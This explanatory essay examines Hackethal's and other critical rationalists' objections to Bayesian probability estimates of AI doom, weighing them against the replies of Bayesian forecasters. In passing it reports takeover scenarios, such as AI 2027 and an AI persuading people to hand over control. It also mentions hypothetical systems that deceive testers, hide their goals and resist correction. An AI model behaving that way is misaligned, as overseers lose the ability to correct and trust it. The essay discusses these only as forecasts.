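# Dennis Hackethal's critique of Bayesian probability estimates of AI doom

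## Hackethal, critical rationalism and the p(doom) figure

Dennis Hackethal is a software engineer and author who writes about artificial intelligence (AI) as a critical rationalist. Critical rationalism is a theory of knowledge created by the philosopher Karl Popper (1902–1994) and developed further by the physicist David Deutsch. AI researchers now commonly state a probability that AI will wipe out humanity, a practice critical rationalists tend to reject. They object that a number between 0 and 1 is the wrong way to grade an idea, and that the outcome depends on discoveries nobody has made yet. Defenders of the practice reply that people have to decide now what to do about AI, and that a rough number is better than none.

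Hackethal has published little on AI danger, most of it in 2019 and 2020. His podcast *Artificial Creativity*, named after a chapter of Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), had 23 episodes by November 2020. He self-published his book, *A Window on Intelligence*, in March 2020. He also has a blog, where he has set out what he calls a neo-Darwinian theory of the mind, and he checks quotations in other people's books, including Deutsch's.

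### The p(doom) figure

"P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability a person gives that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. The term began in the late 2000s as an inside joke among rationalists, a loose community of people interested in reasoning well, according to the Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*. It came to prominence in 2023, after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model and well-known researchers began to warn about AI, according to Wikipedia's article *P(doom)*.

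Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC radio in December 2024 that he put the chance of AI causing human extinction within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". The estimates that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, published in April 2023 included 22 percent for an AI takeover and 46 percent for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. These figures are hard to compare because they are for different events, and Amodei set no time limit.

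In 2023, the best-known survey asked AI researchers how likely it was that AI would lead to extinction, or to similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. *P(doom)* reports a median answer of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. The mean is much higher because a minority of respondents gave very large numbers.

All of these differ from the probabilities an insurer uses. The Cosmos Institute's essay contrasts them with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before their sixth birthday. Anyone with the same records could repeat the calculation. There are no records of how many past civilizations survived building advanced AI. A p(doom) is therefore a *credence*, a degree of belief written as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

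Bayesian epistemology is the view that rational belief consists of such credences. They must obey the rules of probability, and a person must revise them on new evidence by Bayes' theorem. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E, the theorem reads:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / [P(E|H) × P(H) + P(E|not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the credence before seeing the evidence, called the *prior*, and P(H|E) is the credence afterwards. The other terms are how strongly one would expect the evidence if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

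Suppose someone starts with a p(doom) of 0.10 and then learns that a new model deceived its testers. She thinks the probability of this happening was 0.8 if AI is headed for catastrophe and 0.4 if it is not. Her new credence is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.36), or about 0.18. A colleague who accepts the same 0.8 and 0.4 but started at 0.01 ends at about 0.02. Both applied Bayes' theorem correctly, yet their estimates still differ by a factor of about nine. The theorem specifies how to update a credence but not which credence to start with, and in a case like this the 0.8 and 0.4 are also judgements.

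### Critical rationalism

Popper denied that knowledge grows in this way. In his account, it begins with a problem. Someone guesses a solution, and then they or other people criticize and test the guesses and discard those that fail. A guess that survives is still a conjecture, and no number of favourable observations can prove it or even make it probable.

He was rejecting *induction*, the idea that people derive theories from repeated experience and grow more confident with each repetition. Deutsch gives a counterexample in his essay *Creative Blocks* (2012). On the thousands of calendars he had seen, the year always began with 19, until one day it began with 20. Repetition alone would have led him to expect another 19, but he was not surprised, because he knew how calendars work and therefore when the run would end.

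Popper's objection extends to observation. *David Deutsch misquotes Karl Popper's The Myth of the Framework 2* (Hackethal, 2024) reproduces the passage in which Popper denies that the mind passively receives information through the senses. "All observations are theory-impregnated," Popper writes. People notice what their existing ideas lead them to look for. So evidence cannot be the source of a theory, though it can still count against one.

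Popper also argued that scientists cannot be seeking high probability, because they want theories that say a great deal, and the more a theory says about the world, the less probable it is. For example, the statement that it will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday says more than the statement that it will rain on Friday. By the rules of probability, the longer statement cannot be more probable, since there are more ways for it to be false. Popper thought scientists were seeking *verisimilitude*, or closeness to the truth, and he complained that people confuse it with probability. A Bayesian can accept the arithmetic and still want to know which of two bold theories to bet on, so the argument does not by itself make credences useless.

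Deutsch distinguishes good explanations from bad ones by whether they are *hard to vary*, rather than by their probability. *Explanations as Hard to Vary Assertions* describes a good explanation as one whose details fit together so tightly that changing them ruins it. Deutsch's own example is the seasons. One Greek myth blamed winter on the grief of the goddess Demeter, whose daughter had to spend part of each year in the underworld. A storyteller could swap in another god or another emotion and explain winter just as well. The modern explanation, that the Earth's axis is tilted, is hard to vary because it implies that the southern hemisphere has summer while the north has winter, and changing the tilt changes what follows for both.

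In the first chapter of his book, Hackethal applies the same standard to software. A programmer starts from a problem, which Hackethal defines as a conflict between ideas. One of his examples is the printed logarithm tables that sailors once relied on, which people compiled by hand and which contained errors that led to deaths. The tables' actual accuracy conflicted with the desired accuracy, and Charles Babbage's difference engine, a mechanical calculator designed in the early 1800s, was a tentative solution. In Hackethal's account, programmers jump to some solution, try variants and discard the bad ones. "There is no other way," he writes. He considers a program good when few changes would improve how it does its job and most would make it worse. He adds that a hard-to-vary program is not only useful but contains truth, which makes programming part of the general effort to understand the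 world.

### Why an AGI would be a person

That account of programming also explains why Hackethal distinguishes sharply between AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). He writes that every program originates in the programmer's creativity. On this view, an ordinary AI program carries out a solution that a person found, whereas an AGI would have to find solutions itself, by guessing and criticizing as people do. He therefore says in his podcast's description, "To build AGI, we need to reject neuroscience and narrow-AI research." He wants researchers to build a "universal explainer" instead, Deutsch's term for a being that can create any explanation that can be created. The back cover of his book, published in March 2020, claims that the effort to build AGI has made no progress. That was before the large language models that most people now have in mind when they talk about AI.

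Most forecasters define AGI as a system that matches people across most tasks, however it does so. Togelius (2025) compares definitions of AGI and distinguishes Deutsch's from those based on the tasks a system can perform, because Deutsch regards AGI as different in kind.

From his definition Deutsch concludes that an AGI would be a person. The argument runs as follows:

1. A universal computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory.
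2. The brain is a physical system, and thinking is computation, so some program could do what a human mind does.
3. What sets human minds apart is the ability to create explanations, and this ability is universal: whatever anyone can explain, a person can in principle come to understand.
4. Whatever has that ability is a person, whether it runs on neurons or on silicon.
5. An AGI would have that ability, so it would be a person.

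Hackethal states the first step in his opening chapter, where he asserts that all thinking is computation. He also calls the project of understanding reality "unique to people". Together with his call for a universal explainer, this implies that a machine that joined the project would have to be a person. *The Case for a Critical Rationalist Approach to AGI* (2019) starts from the third step, describing the human mind as the only known object that can explain everything explicable.

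The argument depends mostly on its third and fourth steps. Deutsch infers that human understanding has no limit from the reach of the explanations people have already found and from the lack of any good account of where a limit would come from, but nobody has shown this. The fourth step is partly a decision about how to use the word "person". Someone who thinks personhood requires feeling as well as explaining could accept the other premises and reject the conclusion.

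For Deutsch, this conclusion means that an AGI would have rights and that a programmer who forced it to obey would be enslaving it. His interview on the podcast Strange Loop includes a segment on the rights and property of AGIs. He grants in *Creative Blocks* that an exceptionally creative person who turned to evil could do enormous harm, regardless of the hardware that person runs on. He thinks the remedy is criticism and better ideas, which societies already use against bad ideas. A forecaster can reply that an AGI could be copied thousands of times and run at many times human speed, and that no society has had to argue with such a person before. She can also point out that a system might cause a catastrophe without creating explanations in Deutsch's sense, in which case whether it counts as a person has little to do with how dangerous it is.

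### What Hackethal has said about AI danger

Hackethal took up the subject early. The second episode of his podcast, "On the alleged dangers of AGI", appeared no later than 14 May 2019, when the fourth came out. The word "alleged" shows his skepticism, but his argument can't be recovered from the episode notes, which list subjects and references. They point listeners to *Creative Blocks*, a 2018 radio interview with Deutsch, Popper's essay "The Bucket and the Searchlight", and the Pessimists Archive, which collects old newspaper alarms about new technologies. The archive fits poorly with the other items, because concluding that AI is safe from the fact that people once panicked over the bicycle would be induction, which Popper rejected. Hackethal may have meant it only as a reminder that alarm is not evidence of danger, which would be a fair use of it.

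On 6 March 2020 Hackethal released a 21-minute episode on "value alignment", which he describes as the question of how to ensure that an AGI does "the right thing" (his scare quotes). Two weeks later he announced the book, whose eighth chapter is titled "Ethics and Dangers of Intelligence Research".

Hackethal's most provocative statement about AI doom is the title of an interview, *Why Worrying About AI Is Racist, with Dennis Hackethal*. The interview is the second episode of Christofer Lövgren's podcast, Do Explain, and Lövgren lists AI risk among its topics, along with the problem of induction and the difference between AI and AGI. It came out before the eleventh episode, which discusses Hackethal's book and is dated 21 March 2020. The charge of racism makes sense only if AGIs are persons. Dreading a whole class of persons because of what they are made of, before any of them has done anything,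 would then be prejudice. Despite the "AI" in the title, this charge applies only to AGI, because Hackethal does not consider ordinary AI programs persons. It also doesn't apply to much of the actual worry about AI. A researcher who fears a particular system because of how its developers trained it is judging its upbringing, which need not be racist.

None of these statements mentions p(doom), but they were made three years before the term caught on. Hackethal also doesn't argue against credences or Bayes' theorem in his book's opening chapter or in the descriptions and notes of his podcast. He comes closest in the notes to a question-and-answer episode of 17 June 2019, where he recommends Popper's discussion of "Verisimilitude versus Probability" and another text by Popper on how people conflate the two. These recommendations are good evidence that he shares Popper's view of probability,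 but he doesn't explicitly connect them with AI risk.

Other critical rationalists have connected criticism of Bayesian reasoning to the debate about AI risk. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, a post addressed to the rationalists of the forum Less Wrong, reports the claim that attempts at a Bayesian epistemology "cannot work at all", then discusses what critical rationalism implies for making AI friendly. *AGI isn't close*, an entry for the philanthropic Future Fund's prize for essays about AI, attributes the common pessimism about AGI to "Bayesian induction and prophecy". Both texts give their authors' views, and Hackethal was not involved in either.

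The critique of p(doom) that goes with Hackethal's position has to take most of its premises from Popper and Deutsch. Popper argued that evidence can refute a theory but never make it probable, and he gave the first version of the argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Deutsch distinguishes prediction, which follows from a good explanation, from prophecy, which claims to know what depends on knowledge not yet created. Hackethal himself contributes the picture of AGI as a creator of knowledge. If that picture is right, anyone forecasting what an AGI will do is also forecasting ideas that nobody has had yet.

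## The argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Popper published his argument against predicting the growth of knowledge in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He directed it at historicism, not AI. *Historicism* was his word for the belief that history follows laws of development, and that anyone who discovers those laws can predict what comes next. Marxism was his best-known target. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his recollection that he had the book's main arguments by 1935, and that they showed historicism to be "a poor method" without refuting it. He thought the argument in the preface did refute it, "for strictly logical reasons".

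### Popper's premises

The core of the argument is short:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper thought that even people who regard ideas as by-products of economic conditions must accept that knowledge influences history. A vaccine, for example, changes events whatever caused people to invent it. The argument depends mainly on the claim that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge.

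His simplest support for that claim is that people can't know today what they will only find out tomorrow. When Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, asked Deutsch why the future of civilization is unpredictable, Deutsch gave the example of energy. In 1900 physicists had only just discovered radioactivity, and nobody knew that it could be a source of power. Anyone who had known enough to predict nuclear energy would already have made the discovery. Deutsch adds that even if someone had magically told a forecaster in 1900 about nuclear power, she might have wrongly concluded that the world would soon need much less fossil fuel and that carbon dioxide would not build up in the atmosphere. She could not have known that an environmental movement would later stigmatize nuclear energy.

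Popper also offered a proof. He considered a predictor, either a scientist or a calculating machine, that tries to predict its own future results. The predictor can learn which result it will reach only by doing the work that leads to it, and by then it is too late for a prediction. Popper extended this argument to societies, since a society whose members share their findings is in effect one large predictor.

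The proof covers less than critics of AI forecasts need. It doesn't rule out a faster machine working out a slower machine's results in advance, although no such machine is watching humanity. It also concerns the content of future results, and people can know things about a result without knowing its content. On the Effective Altruism Forum, where people discuss how to do the most good, one commenter offered the counterexample that before a coin toss, there is a 50 percent chance that in a minute one will know the coin landed heads. A defender of Popper replied that this predicts only that one will have some knowledge, not what the knowledge will be. Another commenter pointed out that the 50 percent must add something, because one would expect to know the result in a minute whatever the odds were. That seems right, but people can describe both results of a coin toss in advance, which they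 can't do for a physical theory that nobody has thought of.

Popper limited his conclusion in two ways. He accepted conditional predictions about society, such as an economist's prediction that a low cap on rents will lead to a shortage of flats. He rejected a theoretical history that would explain the human past and predict the human future the way theoretical physics does for planets. A column in Mises Wire mentions the objection that Marx described tendencies rather than inevitable events, in which case he may not have been a historicist in Popper's sense. Popper also restricted the argument to developments that new knowledge may influence. A demographer can still estimate the number of 80-year-olds in 2050, provided nobody finds a way to slow aging before then.

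### Prediction and prophecy

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch (2011) draws on Popper's argument to distinguish prediction from prophecy. He defines a *prediction* as a claim about the future derived from a good explanation, and a *prophecy* as a claim to know something that nobody can know yet. The distinction depends on the speaker's basis for the claim, not on whether it comes true. Deutsch told Walker that even a forecast of the orbit of Mars assumes that nobody will decide to move the planet. He still counts it as a prediction because moving Mars would take extreme changes in the human condition.

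Deutsch also goes further than Popper. He says that if new knowledge will significantly affect what happens, no good explanation can predict "the outcome, or the probability of an outcome". Popper's preface is about predicting the course of history. Someone who only gives odds does not claim to know that course, so the argument would not apply to a p(doom) without Deutsch's addition.

Deutsch's main example is the astronomer Martin Rees, who in *Our Final Century* (2003) gave civilization a 50 percent chance of surviving the twenty-first century. Rees was mostly worried about new knowledge. He expected biological weapons to become so easy to make that nobody could keep them from terrorists, and he feared that an engineered microbe might escape from a laboratory. He thought intelligent robots and nanotechnology could be even more threatening in the long run. His conclusion doesn't require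 any of these disasters to be likely, because civilization takes the risk again with each advance and has to be unlucky only once. Rees compared this to Russian roulette. For example, a constant risk of 0.7 percent a year gives about a 50 percent chance of disaster over a century.

Deutsch rejects the comparison because the fate of civilization depends on what people think and do, while nothing a Russian roulette player thinks or does changes the odds. If people learned enough to halve the 0.7 percent annual risk every ten years, the risk over the century would be about 13 percent instead of 50. Whether they will learn that much depends on discoveries they haven't made. Deutsch made a similar objection when Walker asked him about the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compares inventing to drawing beads from an urn that contains a few black ones, each of which destroys civilization. In Deutsch's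 view, every white bead people draw reduces the number of black ones, because fundamental knowledge protects against dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Deutsch concludes from the contrast with roulette that for civilization "the possible outcomes are not yet known, let alone their probabilities". He writes that people in 1900 did not conceive of the internet at all, rather than thinking it unlikely.

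This is true of detailed outcomes, but Rees asked whether civilization will survive the century, and everyone knows the two possible answers to that. Deutsch can reply that knowing the answers doesn't tell anyone how to divide the probability between them. That is a good point, but a different one, since it would hold even if nobody ever had another new idea. Commenters on Less Wrong made a related objection in *David Deutsch on how to think about the future*. One of them wrote that a forecaster can give some probability to a "technological solution that does away with problem X" without knowing what the solution would be. This objection doesn't settle whether such a probability means anything.

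Deutsch also claims that prophecy is biased towards pessimism. His example is the physicist Albert Michelson, who said in 1894 that the important fundamental laws of physics were all known, and that the chance of new discoveries ever replacing them was "exceedingly remote". Relativity and quantum theory soon replaced them. Michelson had unknowingly contributed to this in 1887, when he and Edward Morley observed that the speed of light is the same for every observer, which later became central to Einstein's theory. The example shows that experts can fail to imagine how much will change. It is weaker evidence of a bias towards pessimism, because someone who can't imagine future remedies can't imagine future dangers either. The physics that Michelson failed to foresee led to nuclear weapons as well as nuclear power. And if forecasters knew about the bias, they could correct for it, since, as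 a commenter on Less Wrong noted, it is inconsistent to expect the future to be better than one expects.

Deutsch accepts probability estimates for some disasters. Walker asked him about the philosopher Toby Ord, who estimates a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, taking into account people's responses to the risks. Asked whether people should use such figures to decide which risks to work on, Deutsch said, "Basically, absolutely not." He made an exception for asteroids from the asteroid belt, because astronomers have a good explanation of how they move and can calculate the chance of a collision. He said nobody knows the probability for objects from outside the solar system.

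### From history to AI

Applied to AI doom, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whether AI causes a catastrophe depends on what its builders invent, and on what they and others invent to find and correct their mistakes.
2. If an AGI is a universal explainer, the outcome also depends on ideas that the AGI will have.
3. Nobody has had these ideas yet, so nobody can know their content.
4. When new ideas will significantly affect an outcome, no good explanation gives that outcome or its probability.
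5. So no good explanation gives a p(doom), and anyone who states one is prophesying.

The argument does not depend on the step about AGI, since human inventors are unpredictable enough. It also applies to low estimates, so a p(doom) of 0.01 percent is as much a prophecy as one of 50 percent. Deutsch calls it "blind optimism" to proceed as if one knew that the bad outcomes will not happen.

The opening chapter of Hackethal's book contains material for this argument. He holds there that programmers can only guess and criticize. If so, nobody can say in advance when one of them will succeed or what he will find. His history of the computer illustrates this. Babbage never built his difference engine, which was meant to produce tables for sailors, but he went on to design the analytical engine, which would have been the first universal computer. Someone asked in 1800 about the future of navigation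 tables might have predicted fewer errors, but probably not a machine that could run any program. However, Hackethal tells this story to explain what programming is and draws no conclusion from it about forecasting.

Other followers of Deutsch do draw that conclusion. One of them used the argument on the Effective Altruism Forum against *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years and humans may lose control of them. The writer had believed for about a decade that AI was the greatest threat to humanity, until Deutsch's work changed their mind. Many of the essay's examples come from a video series by Brett Hall, another critic of the scenario. The writer mainly argues that the growth of knowledge is impossible to forecast in principle, however much data goes into the model. They add that admitting the dates may be wrong doesn't save the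 scenario, because the forecasters would still be treating the outcome as inevitable.

However, Hackethal makes predictions that his own argument rules out. He predicts that AI will not cause long-term unemployment and that the future will probably be richer and safer, without any sudden rupture, but these outcomes depend on ideas nobody has had yet. He also maintains that language models only remix their training data. If so, they create no knowledge, and the argument gives no reason to think their behavior is unpredictable. A commenter who agreed with most of the essay wanted Deutsch's views treated as creative conjectures rather than settled truth, and had found little discussion of his book by academic philosophers. Hackethal accepted that the views are conjectures but thought them better explanations than the alternatives.

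*AGI isn't close* makes a slightly different version of the argument. It grants that Bayesian reasoning would work if discovery came to an end, but argues that this will never happen, because every solved problem introduces new ones and reality contains infinitely many possibilities. An infinite number of possibilities doesn't by itself rule out using probabilities, since statisticians routinely use them over infinitely many values, for example when they model people's heights. But statisticians have data that show which distribution to use, which a forecaster of AI doom lacks.

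### Expecting Kasparov to win

The argument assumes that someone who doesn't know the content of future ideas can't know their results either. Deutsch writes that no explanation can predict the content of later ideas "or their effects". He gives an argument for the claim about content but supports the claim about effects mainly with examples.

In an exchange on Less Wrong, a critic of Deutsch answered that people could know that an AGI will destroy or save them without knowing how. He compared this to playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. He expects Kasparov to beat him, although he has no idea which moves Kasparov will play.

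Chess ratings put a number on this. In the Elo system, the expected score of a player rated D points above an opponent, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as half, is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Kasparov's highest Elo rating was 2851, and a good club player might have 1800. The Elo formula converts that difference of 1051 points into an expected score of about 0.998 for Kasparov. It uses only the two ratings, although Kasparov would surely have ideas during the game that nobody had predicted.

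A follower of Deutsch replied that chess programs don't create knowledge, which is beside the point, since Kasparov is not a program. The follower then gave a better answer, that people can predict small amounts of new knowledge in very limited areas. A novelist can predict that she will finish her book before she has worked out the whole plot, but one can infer little from this about predictions that depend on new types of knowledge. The critic objected that "type" isn't well defined.

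Chess differs from the future of AI because its rules fix the legal moves, a game can end in only three ways, and nobody can invent a new piece halfway through. Chess ratings also summarize a large number of past games, while humanity has no past cases like the future of AI to draw on.

An open-ended contest doesn't clearly favor either side. Another commenter argued that an AI would need to excel in only one area, such as chemistry, which it might use to build deadly nanotechnology, or social psychology, which it might use to talk people into handing over control. Without fixed rules, a stronger player has more ways to win, but the weaker player also has more options, such as switching the opponent off or refusing to play.

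The comparison also assumes that the AI is an opponent, as Kasparov is known to be. When the commenter supposed that an AI might decide that human existence stood in the way of its goals, the follower of Deutsch rightly asked why it would. The follower of Deutsch also denied that an AGI would be as far ahead of people as Kasparov is of an amateur, arguing that people are already universal thinkers and that an AGI could differ only in speed and knowledge. The Kasparov example does show that one can predict a result without predicting the ideas behind it. But to estimate p(doom), a forecaster also needs separate reasons to expect both a conflict and a large gap in ability.

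### Trends and explanations

Trends are a better reply than chess, because they occur in open domains. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, held for decades. Each doubling depended on inventions that nobody could have described in advance, yet forecasters could predict the number of transistors by extending the trend. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested using the same trend for AI, to estimate the year when a given sum would buy as much computing power as a brain has. *AI 2027* extrapolated from measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete.

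Popper answered this in *The Poverty of Historicism*, where he wrote that a trend is not a law, and that one that has lasted for centuries can end within a decade when the conditions behind it change. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich extrapolated population growth in *The Population Bomb* and predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. New varieties of wheat and rice, the kind of new knowledge Popper had in mind, helped prevent this. Moore's law and Ehrlich's failed prediction suggest that trends that depend on new knowledge are sometimes reliable, but that past data don't show when. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are best understood as disagreements about the history and future of technological change rather than about the technologies themselves, a description that fits disputes over whether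 a trend will continue.

Climate change makes it hard to dismiss all such forecasts. How much the planet warms by 2100 will depend on batteries, carbon capture and political decisions that nobody can foresee, yet few people conclude that climate projections are worthless. A defender of long-range forecasting made this point on the Effective Altruism Forum and argued that AI differs from the climate only in degree. Others replied that climate scientists have data on a process already under way, whereas nobody has observed human-level AI. Deutsch told Walker that, according to the best explanations, human knowledge is affecting the atmosphere and will affect it more in the future. So he accepts a forecast about something that new knowledge will change, as long as a good explanation supports it.

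Deutsch went further in the same interview. He recalled a book called *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* and praised it for explaining why the Soviet system could not last. The book predicted that the state would not survive until then, and by his count it was only five years out. But the Soviet collapse depended on what millions of people came to think, and on reforms that nobody had devised when the book came out. Deutsch could reply that a state that suppresses criticism is easier to predict because it creates little new knowledge, and he did tell Walker that a static society allows predictions that a dynamic one doesn't. Even so, he accepted an explanation as grounds for predicting an outcome that depended on future ideas.

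Forecasters of AI doom can claim the same treatment. They too have an explanation: developers reward AI systems for behavior that looks good, a system trained this way may pursue goals its developers never intended, and a sufficiently capable one could resist correction. Deutsch may consider this a bad explanation, but then he has to criticize it on its merits, and the unpredictability of knowledge is not such a criticism. But the explanation supports only a conditional prediction, of the kind Popper allowed, that a catastrophe becomes more likely if nobody finds a reliable way to check and correct such systems. To turn that into a p(doom), a forecaster also has to estimate how likely somebody is to find one.

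## Whether a probability of AI catastrophe means anything

Critical rationalists doubt that it means anything to put a probability on somebody finding a way to correct dangerous AI systems. They have three reasons, which people often treat as one: theories don't have probabilities, nobody can weigh possibilities that nobody has thought of, and there is no record of similar events or known mechanism to derive a probability from. The arguments here come from people other than Hackethal, some of whom are not critical rationalists.

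### Theories and events

Popper's argument that scientists aren't looking for probable theories relies on this rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Let A be "AI kills everyone by 2100" and let B be "AI systems hide their goals from their developers". Popper would prefer A and B together as a theory, which researchers can start testing now by looking for hidden goals. Someone deciding how much to spend on preventing extinction would still want the probability of A.

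In *Simple refutation of the ‘Bayesian’ philosophy of science*, Deutsch argues that what scientists value in a theory can't be its probability. His example is the theory that nuclear fusion powers the sun, whose negation explains nothing. If one could measure what scientists value, and the fusion theory had an amount q of it, the negation would have none. But if q were a probability, the negation would have a probability of 1 − q. Deutsch adds that quantum theory and relativity contradict each other, so the probability that both are true is zero, yet together they contain some understanding of the world. His 2016 paper, *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, removes credences from scientific method.

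On Less Wrong, one commenter replied that negations can be worth knowing. Physicists learned a great deal when Michelson and Morley failed to detect the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light. The commenter also suggested assigning a high probability to a more modest statement, that quantum theory gives approximately correct results in certain circumstances. A critical rationalist answered that this statement only predicts results and no longer explains them. Deutsch's argument works against anyone who thinks the purpose of science is to raise credences in true theories, but a Bayesian doesn't have to think that. She can value explanations as much as Deutsch does and reserve credences for the separate question of what will happen.

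A catastrophe by a given date is an event, so neither argument applies to it directly. Neither "AI will have killed everyone by 2100" nor its negation is an explanation, but exactly one of them will turn out to be true. Some critical rationalists accept this distinction between events and explanations. In the discussion under *misc raw responses to a tract of Critical Rationalism*, a former student of Deutsch wrote that if someone insisted on a probability for his beliefs, he might say "0% or infinitesimal", but that probability really applies to physical events.

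The objection can still apply to the probability of an event, because forecasters often calculate it by weighting theories. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 if current training methods give AI systems hidden goals, and 0.01 if they don't. She gives the first theory a weight of 0.2. Her p(doom) is then 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01, or about 0.11. A critical rationalist will deny that the 0.2 and the 0.8 mean anything. This would also explain why Deutsch makes an exception for asteroids, since astronomers don't need to average over rival theories to predict impacts. The forecaster can replace the theory with an event, such as a laboratory catching a system with a hidden goal by 2030, but then she has to explain where her probability for that event comes from.

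### The coherence argument

Bayesians have a general argument for credences, which applies to any event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, Bayesians study the rules that credences should follow. One argument for the rules of probability uses a *Dutch book*, which fabricatidiem's *Cooking the Dutch Books* describes as a betting scenario in which anyone who breaks those rules is certain to lose money.

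Suppose someone has a credence of 0.3 that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a credence of 0.8 that it won't. If she bets according to her credences, she will pay 30 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if the catastrophe happens, and 80 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't. She has then paid $1.10 for two tickets, and exactly one will return $1, so she loses 10 cents whether or not the catastrophe happens. To avoid a guaranteed loss, her two credences have to add up to 1.

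The argument doesn't determine which credences to have. A p(doom) of 0.99 is as coherent as one of 0.01, provided the person assigns the remaining probability to survival. The argument also assumes that she will name a single price at which she would either buy or sell each ticket. She could instead offer at most 2 cents for the catastrophe ticket and at most 60 cents for the survival ticket, and refuse all other bets. Nobody could then guarantee that she loses money. If the catastrophe is extinction, the catastrophe ticket is worthless even when it wins, because nobody is left to collect. People can avoid this last problem with a loan, in which the pessimist takes money now and repays more later if everyone is still alive.

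In *The Credence Assumption*, the critical rationalist Masrani criticizes Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from a few conditions on reasonable belief. He disputes the condition that a single number can represent how plausible a statement is, arguing that nothing in the laws of physics requires this and that people are free not to assume it. He allows for an instrumentalist view, on which people may use probabilities as a tool. He also claims that a perfect rule for making decisions would be undesirable because it would end critical discussion. This seems wrong, since people could still criticize the numbers that others put into the rule.

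### Shapira against Masrani and Chugg

Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, debated these questions with the entrepreneur Liron Shapira in Doom Debates' *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* (2024). Shapira took the Bayesian side, while Masrani and Chugg took Popper's. Shapira is a follower of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who considers catastrophe almost certain. They spent most of the debate, which lasted more than two and a half hours, on the theory of knowledge and left superintelligence for a second episode.

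A large part concerned *Solomonoff induction*, a formal account of where a Bayesian's priors come from. It treats every hypothesis as a computer program that outputs predictions, and gives shorter programs a higher starting probability. No real computer can carry it out in full, so its supporters treat it as an ideal. Masrani has written what he considers a disproof of it. He and Chugg also brought up Popper's preference for theories with high *content*, Popper's term for how much information a theory conveys.

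Masrani had stated his main worry earlier, in *Probabilities Without Measurements*. He worried that when there is no data, a statistician has to stop, but a Bayesian can always substitute beliefs and keep calculating. Masrani thought this was widespread among effective altruists.

Shapira had defended putting a number on doom in an interview recorded in December 2023, now published as *Who Was Liron Shapira BEFORE Doom Debates*. The interviewer repeated Deutsch's joke that you get a p(doom) by picking a number between zero and one that isn't too close to either end. Shapira put his own figure at 50 percent by 2040 and said it could be anything from 10 to 90. He called it "crazy" to squeeze many different pictures of the future into one number, but said a person who has to act needs one number to calculate with. He then asked his critics to consider a figure of 0.01 percent. Most people would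 call that too low, he argued, so they must think some numbers are better than others. If they kept raising the figure, they would eventually reach one that seemed rough but reasonable.

This shows that people who call every p(doom) meaningless usually don't act as if they believed it, but it doesn't justify an estimate of 50 percent. A person could agree that 0.01 percent is too low and still have no way to choose between 1 percent and 60 percent. Shapira seems to accept this, because he said he didn't want to "nitpick 10 versus 50" and would be happy if people reached 10 percent. For him, the number mainly separates those who think the danger is serious from those who don't.

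### Possibilities nobody has thought of

Even if catastrophe and no catastrophe are the only outcomes that matter, a forecaster needs some way to divide the probability between them. The blogger Scott Alexander proposes a starting point in his Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He compares a fair coin, a coin biased towards an unknown side, and an unknown process whose results someone has sorted into two bins labelled heads and tails. He argues that the probability of heads is 50 percent for all three, although we know a lot about the first and almost nothing about the last. A probability describes the balance between outcomes, and anyone who also wants to know how much evidence is behind it can ask about that separately.

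Alexander concludes that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent. Masrani and Chugg answered him in an episode of their podcast, *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, whose notes call his use of 50 percent "insane". The problem is that the probability depends on how one sorts the outcomes. Someone who distinguishes extinction, permanent loss of control and a good future, and knows nothing about any of them, would by the same reasoning give catastrophe two chances in three. If she also splits the good future into ten kinds, the probability of catastrophe drops to two in twelve, and since she knows nothing about the outcomes, she has no basis for choosing one list over the other.

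Alexander reasonably replies that nobody is in this position. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that the world has lasted a very long time. They also know that AI is more dangerous than a new kind of nutcracker. But then the result depends on how someone weighs these facts, and the 50 percent doesn't affect it.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants analysts to report their ignorance separately. He imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides, and three sides that nobody has seen. One of the three visible sides has a star, so someone might put the probability of a star at 1/3. The evidence for a star covers only one side out of six, which gives what he calls a Belief of 1/6. The evidence against it covers two sides, which leaves a Plausibility of 4/6, and the gap between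 Belief and Plausibility is ignorance.

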